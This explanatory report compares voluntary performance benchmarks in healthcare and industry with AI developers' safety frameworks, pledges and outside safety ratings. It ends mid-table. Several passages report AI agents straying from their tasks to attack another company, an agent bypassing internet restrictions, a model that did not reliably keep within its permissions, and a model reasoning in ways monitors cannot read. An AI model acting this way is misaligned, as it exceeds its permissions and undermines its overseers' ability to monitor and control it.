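Gains seem to last longer when the better way of working doesn't depend on people remembering it. Kaiser ended payments for both cervical screening and eye checks, but clinicians still received a printed list at each visit that showed whether a woman's cervical screening was due. For eye checks, Kaiser stopped sending its facilities lists of patients to remind. Cervical screening then fell by about 0.7 points a year and eye checks by about 1.9. Lester and colleagues give larger estimates, 1.6 and 3.1, probably because they measured the change against the years with payment, but they also found that eye checks fell faster. The comparison is only suggestive, because it covers just two kinds of screening, which differ in many other ways.

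A routine built into software lasts only while the software is switched on. In the antibiotic trial, accountable justification had the largest effect, but most of that effect was gone within a year after the prompts were removed. Recipe changes last longer. Once a manufacturer has taken salt out of a breakfast cereal, shoppers eat less salt without having to do anything, and this continues unless the manufacturer decides to put the salt back.

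Continued measurement helps organisers notice a decline, although it may not prevent one. Kaiser kept measuring cervical screening and sending the results to its facilities, but the rate still fell for five years. Because it had the figures, Kaiser could see the decline and restore the payment. In Britain, the national database stopped tracking measures once the payments for them ended, so researchers had to reconstruct the results from patients' records. Where measurement is cheap, there may be little reason to stop. Linder told Northwestern University that it may make sense for clinics to keep the antibiotic interventions permanently.

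Somebody also has to be responsible for the standard and raise it when most members have reached it. Otherwise, nearly everyone will end up passing it and have little reason to improve further. Britain's salt programme made faster progress when an independent agency set the targets than when food companies did, though this is only one case and the agency also had ministers' threats behind it.

Moving on to new goals can be worth some decline in performance on the old ones. Kaiser dropped its payments for the two kinds of screening because the rates were already high and had stopped responding to the payments, and because it wanted facilities to concentrate on problems such as heart disease. Among its patients with high blood pressure, the share who had it under control rose from 58.3% in 2002 to 78.2% in 2007. Kaiser may well have prevented more illness this way than it caused by letting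 some screening slip, although nobody has calculated whether it did. Lester and colleagues suggest that organisers who drop an incentive should keep measuring the care it covered and decide in advance how large a fall would make them consider bringing it back.

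## What AI developers have promised and how far they keep it

AI developers with safety frameworks set their own standards for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and report their own progress, as the food companies did in Britain's Responsibility Deal.

People discussing these frameworks often confuse whether a company has published one, whether it is strict enough to prevent serious harm, and whether the company follows it. A company might keep every promise in a weak framework, break its promises in a strict one, or test its models carefully without publishing a framework.

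### What a framework contains

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a Frontier Safety Framework. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists the common elements of such documents: tests, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security measures, and other responses, from restricting access to pausing development.

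A company first names the risks it will monitor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. Nine of the companies monitored two to four kinds of risk, typically drawn from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of human control over AI. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

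Companies disagree about which risks their safety frameworks should cover. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Companies also differ on how severe a disaster must be to count. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

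For each risk, the company then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it promises to act. Some thresholds are specific. For example, a model would cross one of OpenAI's if it produced a generation's worth of AI progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months. But most companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help a model would have to give a weapon-maker to qualify.

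Testers then try to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold. They have to work hard to draw out its abilities, because a determined attacker will. They also have to repeat the tests, since new tools and extra training can make an existing model more dangerous. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promises to test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies barely commit to a schedule.

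When a model crosses a threshold, its developer is supposed to apply safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, from theft. Others stop customers from misusing the model, for example by blocking dangerous requests. Amazon names the encryption standards it uses, whereas xAI says only that its information security is "appropriate". No company states a measurable target for its protections against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

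The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes how OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are good enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and management makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. Only OpenAI and Naver describe this kind of board oversight in any detail. At most of the other companies, the chief executive has a great deal of discretion.

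### From test result to release

In 2026 an OpenAI model called Astra crossed one of these thresholds, and much of what happened is public. OpenAI has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development.

According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's rules then call for halting further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

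Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test in which models write attacks on known flaws, according to NDTV Profit's *New AI Models, Critical Threshold, And A Design Debate*. A model might do well on such a test because the flaws were in its training data. OpenAI also ran an internal test designed to avoid this problem, in which Astra found two previously unknown flaws.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model was the company's first to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the release by several weeks to build and test stronger protections. At first, only vetted users could use the most advanced cyber features.

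OpenAI can still release a model rated Critical, but only under certain conditions. By late October it had released a second model with that rating, GPT-6.1 Terra, to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users. OpenAI kept the protections built for Astra and charged developers half the price of Terra's predecessor.

Outsiders can see the rating, the delay and the restricted access, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the safeguards. Outsiders also cannot tell when Astra first became Critical, which matters because the rules apply during development. OpenAI had warned earlier that the model might reach that level. In August Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with training runs until they met stricter requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Constantin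 (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

It is unclear how much of this caution came from the framework. In July OpenAI's AI agents had strayed from their assigned tasks and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI would have had good reason to slow down after that even without a written threshold. In August it began to rewrite the framework, which suggests managers did not think the existing rules were enough.

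Some researchers were most alarmed by reports that Astra does part of its reasoning in internal calculations that people cannot read. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, called this "the single worst development for AI security and safety to date". The cyber threshold also did not cover this concern, because a capability threshold measures what a model can do, not how easily people can monitor it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company tests for this separately, during training and before release.

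OpenAI's rules are still changing. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing the most advanced training runs, and said OpenAI was working on a framework to codify the practice. The November post described a safety review at each stage of a model's development, but said only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's conclusions.

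### From the White House to Seoul

Leading AI companies made their first major promises to a government in July 2023, when seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have experts attack their models in search of weaknesses, protect model weights, label AI-generated images and audio, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The White House set no penalties and created no system for checking whether the companies kept their promises.

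At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety framework. Others joined later. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, reaching at least twelve by November, according to Bengio and colleagues. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) also counted twelve in September 2026, so growth seems to have stalled. Stelling and colleagues list the companies as of spring 2026.

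| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| Promised one but had not published it | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Neither promised nor published one | Alibaba, DeepSeek |

The list leaves out IBM and Samsung, which were among the 16 original signatories. Ten of those 16 appear in the top row. The best-known American developers have all published a framework, but none of the five Chinese companies in the table has. OpenAI's framework does not make DeepSeek's models safer, so even excellent frameworks would leave part of the industry uncovered.

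For some companies, publishing a framework is no longer voluntary. California now requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. In the European Union, companies that sign a code of practice must keep a framework and send updates to regulators. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a survey of the field, describes corporate practice as moving from voluntary commitments towards specific requirements. But companies still choose much of what they promise, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation in California.

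### How far companies kept their White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories on the 2023 promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to staff who need it. For each indicator, they looked for evidence in what the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest.

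The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. Scores varied just as much between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Attacking their own models to find weaknesses | 35% |
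| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The 92% average for labelling overstates how well the companies did, because half of them made no models that produce audio or images and received full marks for having nothing to label. Without those 32 points, the average across all commitments would be about 50%. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84% on labelling, better than on any other promise.

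The average score for protecting model weights depends on how Palantir, a data analysis company, is scored. The paper's tables give Palantir full marks, but its text lists the company among those that scored zero. The abstract reports an average of 17%, which matches the other scores only if Palantir scored zero. Whichever score is right, there is less evidence that companies protect model weights than that they keep any of their other promises.

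#### Silence and broken promises

A low score for security may not mean poor security. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they could not find enough public evidence that a company had kept its promise, so a company that protected its model weights well but published nothing about it would score zero. Companies have some reason to hide security details from thieves, and only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. Some signatories hardly develop models of their own, so they had few weights to protect.

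Asking companies directly can fill gaps in what they publish. Melissa Heikkilä questioned the first seven signatories for *MIT Technology Review* in 2024, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on attacking models to find weaknesses and on labelling, but less on sharing information and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The replies were short, though, and companies can judge themselves too generously. Salesforce said it had kept a promise by offering rewards for reporting security flaws, but Wang and colleagues gave it no credit because it did not say that the scheme covered AI.

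The scoring could also be too lenient, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company was doing something else that undermined them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes sexual exploitation harder to detect.

#### What the promises changed

The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%. This gap may well be a selection effect rather than an effect of membership, since the forum includes the biggest developers, which have more models to report on and more staff to write the reports. The first seven signatories also scored higher than those that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier signatories' existing business practices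 better matched the commitments.

The study has no estimate of what companies would have done without the promises. All 16 companies published information about what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. None provided enough evidence that it had helped the public understand the technology, work that brings in less business. One would expect this pattern if companies mostly kept the promises that suited them anyway, but the scores alone cannot prove that they did.

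### How strict the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks themselves, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% in four areas: finding risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, reducing risk, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. The "combined best" column in the table shows what a company would score if it copied the strongest existing promise on every criterion.

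| Area | Median | Highest-scoring company | Combined best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in a field this young, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. That is a reasonable excuse for low scores in risk analysis, where even the combined best is only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well. It is a weaker excuse for poor governance, because banks have long had internal auditors and risk committees. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

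The exact scores deserve some caution. SaferAI researchers helped develop the standard the criteria are based on, and SaferAI contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score. Rankings also depend on what an assessor counts. Meta beat Google DeepMind here, by 21% to 20%, but did worse in broader assessments such as the AI Safety Index, which also consider what companies do outside their frameworks. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

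#### Promises that are hard to break

Vague wording in the commitments is a bigger problem than any single score. xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if dangers become serious, so it could leave the system running without breaking that promise. OpenAI's rule on halting development at the Critical level is firmer, although management still decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. No company scored above 50% for having a clear policy of stopping work when its safeguards fall short.

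Several frameworks also tie a company's precautions to what its competitors do. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as the overall level of risk does not rise. The Frontier Model Forum has defended this kind of flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But if companies base their standards on each other's, one that lowers its standards gives the rest a reason to do the same.

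Flexible wording is easier to defend when companies use frameworks to learn, because they are preparing for abilities that no model has yet shown. A rule that looks sensible today may turn out to be useless. Stelling and colleagues accept this, but conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for companies' own learning than as promises that outsiders can check. The AI commentator thezvi reached a similar view of Anthropic's newer policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calling it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He still expected it to have some influence on what Anthropic does.

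### Whether companies follow their frameworks

Wang and colleagues examined the older White House promises, and Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks as written, so neither set of scores shows whether companies follow their frameworks. A company that wrote strong promises and ignored them would score better in the SaferAI assessment than one with good safety practices and a thin document.

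The remaining evidence is mostly individual cases. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests and limits, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. OpenAI's handling of Astra looks better, since the company announced an unwelcome rating and delayed parts of a valuable product. It says it has also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But most of the evidence on OpenAI's conduct comes from OpenAI itself, and companies are more likely to publicise keeping a rule than breaking one.

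Stricter promises can also lead to lower compliance. Suppose one company promises to publish its test results before every release and does so nine times out of ten, while another promises only to "consider" publishing and never publishes. Only the first has broken a promise, although the public knows far more about its models. California's fines could worsen this problem, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to make fewer of them. Outside compliance reviewers would catch the first company's missing report but could not find the second company in breach.

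## How AI safety scores and pledges have changed

A developer that promises little in its safety framework can still look bad when outsiders grade it. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies since December 2024. Its latest *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. In a short summary, the institute describes the aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

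Companies can ignore the Future of Life Institute's survey but cannot opt out of a grade, so the Index is more like Leapfrog's hospital grades than a scheme that members choose to join. On 2 December 2026, the July edition was still the latest listed on the institute's home page.

### How the panel grades

The institute's staff collect company documents, news reports and test results, sort them by indicator, and send them, with any survey answers, to a panel of outside experts. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Existential safety covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

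Experts grade the companies from A+ to F in the domains they know, using fixed standards rather than comparing the companies with each other. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them within each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores, so a drop of one full grade in any domain lowers it by about 0.17 points.

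The earlier scores in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and the summer and winter editions of its *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
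| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Experts on the panel | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Companies that answered the survey | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

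### Whether the scores have improved

Six companies appear in all four editions. Their average score rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then 1.74, before falling to 1.63 in July 2026. Most of the gain came between the first two editions, when the Index changed most, so it may not reflect real improvement. The institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 and dropped some that had little to do with dangerous AI, such as whether companies offset their carbon emissions. OpenAI's score rose by 0.78 points between those two editions.

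The two summer editions are a fairer comparison. The average score of the seven companies in both barely changed, rising from 1.40 to 1.47 in a year.

The panel has changed too. Only David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell have served on all four panels. If the institute replaced one of seven experts with someone who graded every company a full letter lower, every overall score would fall by 0.14 points even though no company had done anything differently.

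OpenAI's fall from C+ to C is much smaller than that. Its score dropped by 0.03 points, just enough to take it below 2.3, the boundary for a C+. The institute still describes the new score as a C+ in its text but lists it as a C in its table. The lower grade is therefore not evidence that OpenAI became less careful.

xAI lost 0.52 points and DeepSeek 0.55, which is more than one stricter expert could easily explain. But DeepSeek's score had risen by 0.65 points in the previous five months. It is hard to believe that the company became much safer and then much less safe within a year, so some of this swing probably comes from the grading.

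The average for all graded companies is also misleading. It fell from 1.56 in December 2025 to 1.27 in July 2026, but about two-fifths of the drop came from adding Mistral, which scored lowest. The published averages of American health plans were misleading for a similar reason, since they rose when poor performers withdrew.

#### Meta, xAI and the survey

Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth. It had published a more detailed framework in April 2026, run more tests on its models and, unlike in 2025, answered the survey. Compared with its grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), it improved in four of the six domains but fell from D+ to D- in current harms. The institute had just added indicators for serious incidents and military work to that domain, so the lower grade doesn't prove that Meta's products had become more harmful. Still, Meta rose more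 because of its documents and tests than because of its record on current harms.

xAI went the other way, from fourth to seventh. Four companies ignored the survey: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and, for the first time, xAI. xAI's grade for information sharing fell from C to D. That fall would account for about a third of its overall loss. The panel also found what one member called "gaping holes" in its tests for dangerous abilities, so silence was not its only problem.

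The Future of Life Institute often cannot tell whether a company is neglecting safety or just not disclosing what it does. Wang and colleagues had the same problem when they scored the White House promises. The institute also cannot check most of what companies tell it, and it does not assess protection of model weights because companies disclose so little about it.

Mistral complained to Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the Index penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safety controls. That could explain a low mark for built-in safeguards, but Mistral has also yet to publish the safety framework it promised in Seoul, which the complaint doesn't explain.

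Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned for drastic action on AI and that several panel members share its fears. A worried panel may well grade harshly, but if it is equally harsh every time, the scores will be lower without the trend being distorted.

#### Whether companies took the advice

Each edition includes recommendations for companies, so readers can check whether they were followed. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done. A year later, only Anthropic of the four had done so. Google DeepMind and Meta had taken partial steps, such as sharing details in the survey. The institute also urged Zhipu AI and DeepSeek to publish safety frameworks, but neither did.

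It is hard to credit the Index even when a company improves, as OpenAI's biggest rise shows. In *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, Hardin (2025) attributes OpenAI's move into second place partly to its publishing a whistleblowing policy and answering the survey. But OpenAI published the policy only after journalists revealed its highly restrictive clauses, so the press probably deserves more of the credit than the Index.

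New laws could also explain the changes. Five companies published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Every leading developer receives a grade, so there is no ungraded group for comparison.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", citing the growing number of companies that answer it. That number rose from two to five in the first year and has stayed at five since, because Meta joined as xAI dropped out. The survey has probably made some companies more open, but the grades show little sign that it has made them much safer.

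### Stanford's transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford University, is narrower than the AI Safety Index. It scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about, for example, the data and computing power used to build a model and how people use it. Publishing more improves what this index measures, whereas it may raise a developer's score on the AI Safety Index only by making existing practices easier to see.

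The average score was 37 in the first edition (October 2023). According to Stanford (2025), it fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, so nearly all the early gain seems to have disappeared.

The first two editions of the index used the same 100 indicators, but the researchers collected evidence differently. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked developers to submit reports. Some developers then released information they had never published before. Part of the 21-point rise was therefore a real gain in openness, which the researchers' requests helped to bring about.

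In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and added several new companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The 18-point fall therefore combines the effects of tougher or different questions, new companies and any real loss of openness. To separate these effects, someone would have to rescore the companies from the 2024 edition on the new indicators.

Differences between companies within the 2025 edition are more reliable, because all 13 faced the same questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Stanford concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it, and much less on industry-wide incentives. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) suggest that the large developers in the Frontier Model Forum score in the middle because they avoid the embarrassment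 of coming last and would gain little from coming first. If so, reputational pressure affects AI developers much as it affected English hospitals, where it mainly led the worst performers to improve.

### What happened to the pause pledges

All six companies in the first AI Safety Index had signed the Seoul commitments of 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute, these included setting conditions for pausing development if a company could not manage the risks. By the summer of 2026, the panel had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pause pledges.

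The table compares what each company first promised in its own framework with the rules in force in mid-2026.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models | 2026: consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors are doing |
| OpenAI | 2023: stop developing a model that remained at the Critical level after safeguards | 2025: halt at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, with room to adjust its requirements if a rival is less careful |
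| Google DeepMind | 2024: put development or deployment on hold, or take other precautions, if safeguards were not ready | 2026: release a model only after an internal body judges the remaining risk acceptable |
| Meta | 2025: stop development if it could not reduce a critical risk | 2026: senior executives may ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve release |

Anthropic made the clearest change when it replaced its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The revised policy is stronger in some other ways. Anthropic now promises to commission an outside compliance review about once a year. Its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must also both approve if Anthropic justifies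 going ahead mainly by arguing that competitors pose a greater risk anyway.

OpenAI's pledge was already weaker by April 2025, more than a year before the panel criticised it. The newer rule might let development resume sooner, because a company can specify adequate safeguards before it has built them. Google DeepMind's original promise allowed the company to take other precautions instead of stopping. Its current rule puts a condition on release but, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, does not specify who makes the decision. The institute does not list stopping development among the options for Meta's executives.

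Russell, the panel member, told the Future of Life Institute that companies are now planning to release their new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the documents, which only leave companies free to release a risky model in some circumstances.

#### Better grades for weaker promises

The Index's grades largely did not reflect this retreat. One panel member wrote that Anthropic's decision had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's safety framework grade rose from C+ to B- between December 2025 and July 2026. Meta's rose from D+ to C-, OpenAI's stayed at C+ and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C.

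This can happen because the domain grade combines everything in a framework, so more detailed thresholds and a promise of outside review can outweigh the loss of a pause pledge. In 2024 the institute had a separate "conditional pauses" indicator, but it has since reorganised the domain into four broad indicators, none of which is about pausing. A separate grade for pause pledges would have made the retreat much easier to see.

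#### Why the companies changed them

Competition is the common reason for these changes. Anthropic now compares the risk it adds with the risk that competitors would create anyway. OpenAI's exception for less careful rivals reflects the same concern. Google DeepMind argued in a February 2025 revision that some safeguards do little for society unless other developers adopt them too. Meta's reasons are less clear, although one panel member thought the same condition applied to "all the developers".

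The argument is reasonable for a single company. If four reckless competitors continue, a careful company that stops may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone much safer. But each competitor can make the same argument.

Suppose five developers each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, for a total of 10%. If all five paused, the risk would fall to zero. If one pauses, it falls to 8%, which that developer can describe as unavoidable. All five can reason this way, so nobody pauses and the risk remains 10%. The published frameworks let companies respond to each other's weaker standards, but do little to get them all to pause.

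Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they would support a slowdown or pause if everyone joined, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has also expressed support. The Future of Life Institute notes that these offers depend on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms outsiders could verify. The proposals do not define what would start such a pause or who would end it. A joint pause would solve the problem in the example, but for now each company has replaced a promise about its own conduct with an offer that takes effect only if all the others act too.

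### The pauses and withheld releases of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held back several models and stopped some of their work, despite their weaker pledges. A company's framework is a good explanation for such a decision if the company acts because a model has reached a threshold, before anything has gone wrong. The framework probably mattered less if the company acts soon after a security incident or a government order.

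#### Mythos and the government's orders

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a few trusted organisations access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* attributes the decision to fears that criminals would misuse it. The restraint was voluntary, because the US government did not restrict Anthropic's models until about two months later. It is less clear that Anthropic's written policy led to the decision. Any company might hesitate to sell a tool that could break into its own customers' computers, and Anthropic could still earn money and goodwill by supplying it to defenders.

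Government pressure explains the restrictions in the following months much better. In June the government limited access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds. The government lifted its ban on 30 June, according to NDTV. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" at the government's request, before launching it publicly on 9 July. Although this was a request, OpenAI had just seen the government restrict a competitor's products. These cases are therefore poor evidence of what companies do without sanctions.

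#### The training pauses

In August OpenAI began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that it used to prepare its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic also said, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

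The best explanation for the timing is that both companies had recently disclosed security incidents involving their own models. OpenAI's framework may have contributed, because the company had said in early August that it could not rule out Astra reaching the Critical level. A binding pledge cannot have been the main cause for Anthropic, which had weakened its pledge six months earlier.

This is some evidence against the panel's more pessimistic conclusions, because it shows that a company can stop some of its work without a strict promise to do so. But Anthropic chose what to stop and for how long, and it stopped after the incidents. A pause pledge is most useful before the first incident, when managers have less reason to stop.

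In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause of most training, testing and use of its most capable models with outside tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked the pause to an incident that month, while the Associated Press cited incidents from the summer. In both accounts, the immediate reason was a security failure. The company said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it would decide for itself when that was.

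#### Astra's Critical rating

GPT-6 Astra is the strongest evidence for the framework. OpenAI published the model's Critical rating for cyber risk and delayed and restricted its release, much as its own rules required. Managers who cared only about immediate sales would have preferred a lower rating.

But OpenAI had other reasons for caution. It was still dealing with the July incident, and the government had intervened over its previous model. It could also keep most of Astra on sale by restricting only the dangerous features, and a Critical rating may even have helped it advertise the model's power. The framework probably determined the form of the restrictions, while recent events made it riskier for OpenAI to ignore its own rules.

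#### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that in these tests the model did not reliably keep to what it had permission to do. The report appeared the day before OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI, so the company may also have had political reasons to look careful.

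Commercial interest could have favoured either choice. A delay gave competitors time to catch up, but businesses are unlikely to pay for an AI agent that might do things they have not authorised. OpenAI also had good reason to take this test result seriously because its agents had gone beyond their tasks in a number of incidents over the summer.

OpenAI more likely held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it could not trust the model to stay within its limits than because of a capability threshold. The company's cyber threshold does not measure that problem. OpenAI also released GPT-6.1 Terra despite its Critical rating, so that rating alone did not keep a model off the market.

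## Which conditions for success AI safety frameworks meet

OpenAI and Anthropic showed caution after the summer's incidents, but that caution may fade once managers stop worrying about the incidents. Evidence from healthcare and industry supports eight conditions under which a voluntary benchmark is more likely to keep its members careful, though the evidence is much stronger for some conditions than for others.

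### The eight conditions

There is strong evidence that voluntary benchmarks need near-complete participation to work, because heart-surgery programmes and American health plans with poor scores were more likely to keep their results private. Responsible Care instead attracted the dirtier chemical companies, but most firms in the industry did not join.

There is also strong evidence that benchmarks should measure something close to the outcome. Ontario's near-perfect checklist scores came without a clear fall in deaths, and Responsible Care's audits of management systems had no discernible effect on emissions. But publishing outcomes doesn't necessarily improve them, and there is no sign that death rates improved because Medicare published them.

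The evidence for outside checks on the data is moderate. Inspectors exposed the altered response times at English ambulance services, but auditors did not make Responsible Care effective, perhaps because they checked the wrong thing.

There is moderate evidence that voluntary benchmarks work better when participants care what their peers think, and when they have the means to improve. Emails comparing doctors with the best performers reduced unnecessary antibiotic prescribing, though most of the advantage had disappeared a year later. Feedback tended to work better alongside training or an action plan, but few trials tested these additions separately.

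Moderate evidence also supports a credible regulatory threat as a condition for success. Coglianese and Nash considered it important, but it was not enough to make Responsible Care reduce pollution.

The Wisconsin and Ontario studies are moderate evidence that publicity prompts efforts to improve care, but weak evidence that care improves as a result. Hibbard recommended that reports be regular and easy to understand, but nobody has properly tested how much this matters.

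There is only weak evidence that voluntary benchmarks work better when members cannot quietly loosen the standard. It comes mostly from Britain's salt programme, where companies gained control of their targets at about the same time as outside monitoring and the threat of a law weakened, so the effects of these changes are hard to separate.

| Condition | Support | Do AI developers meet it? | Evidence |
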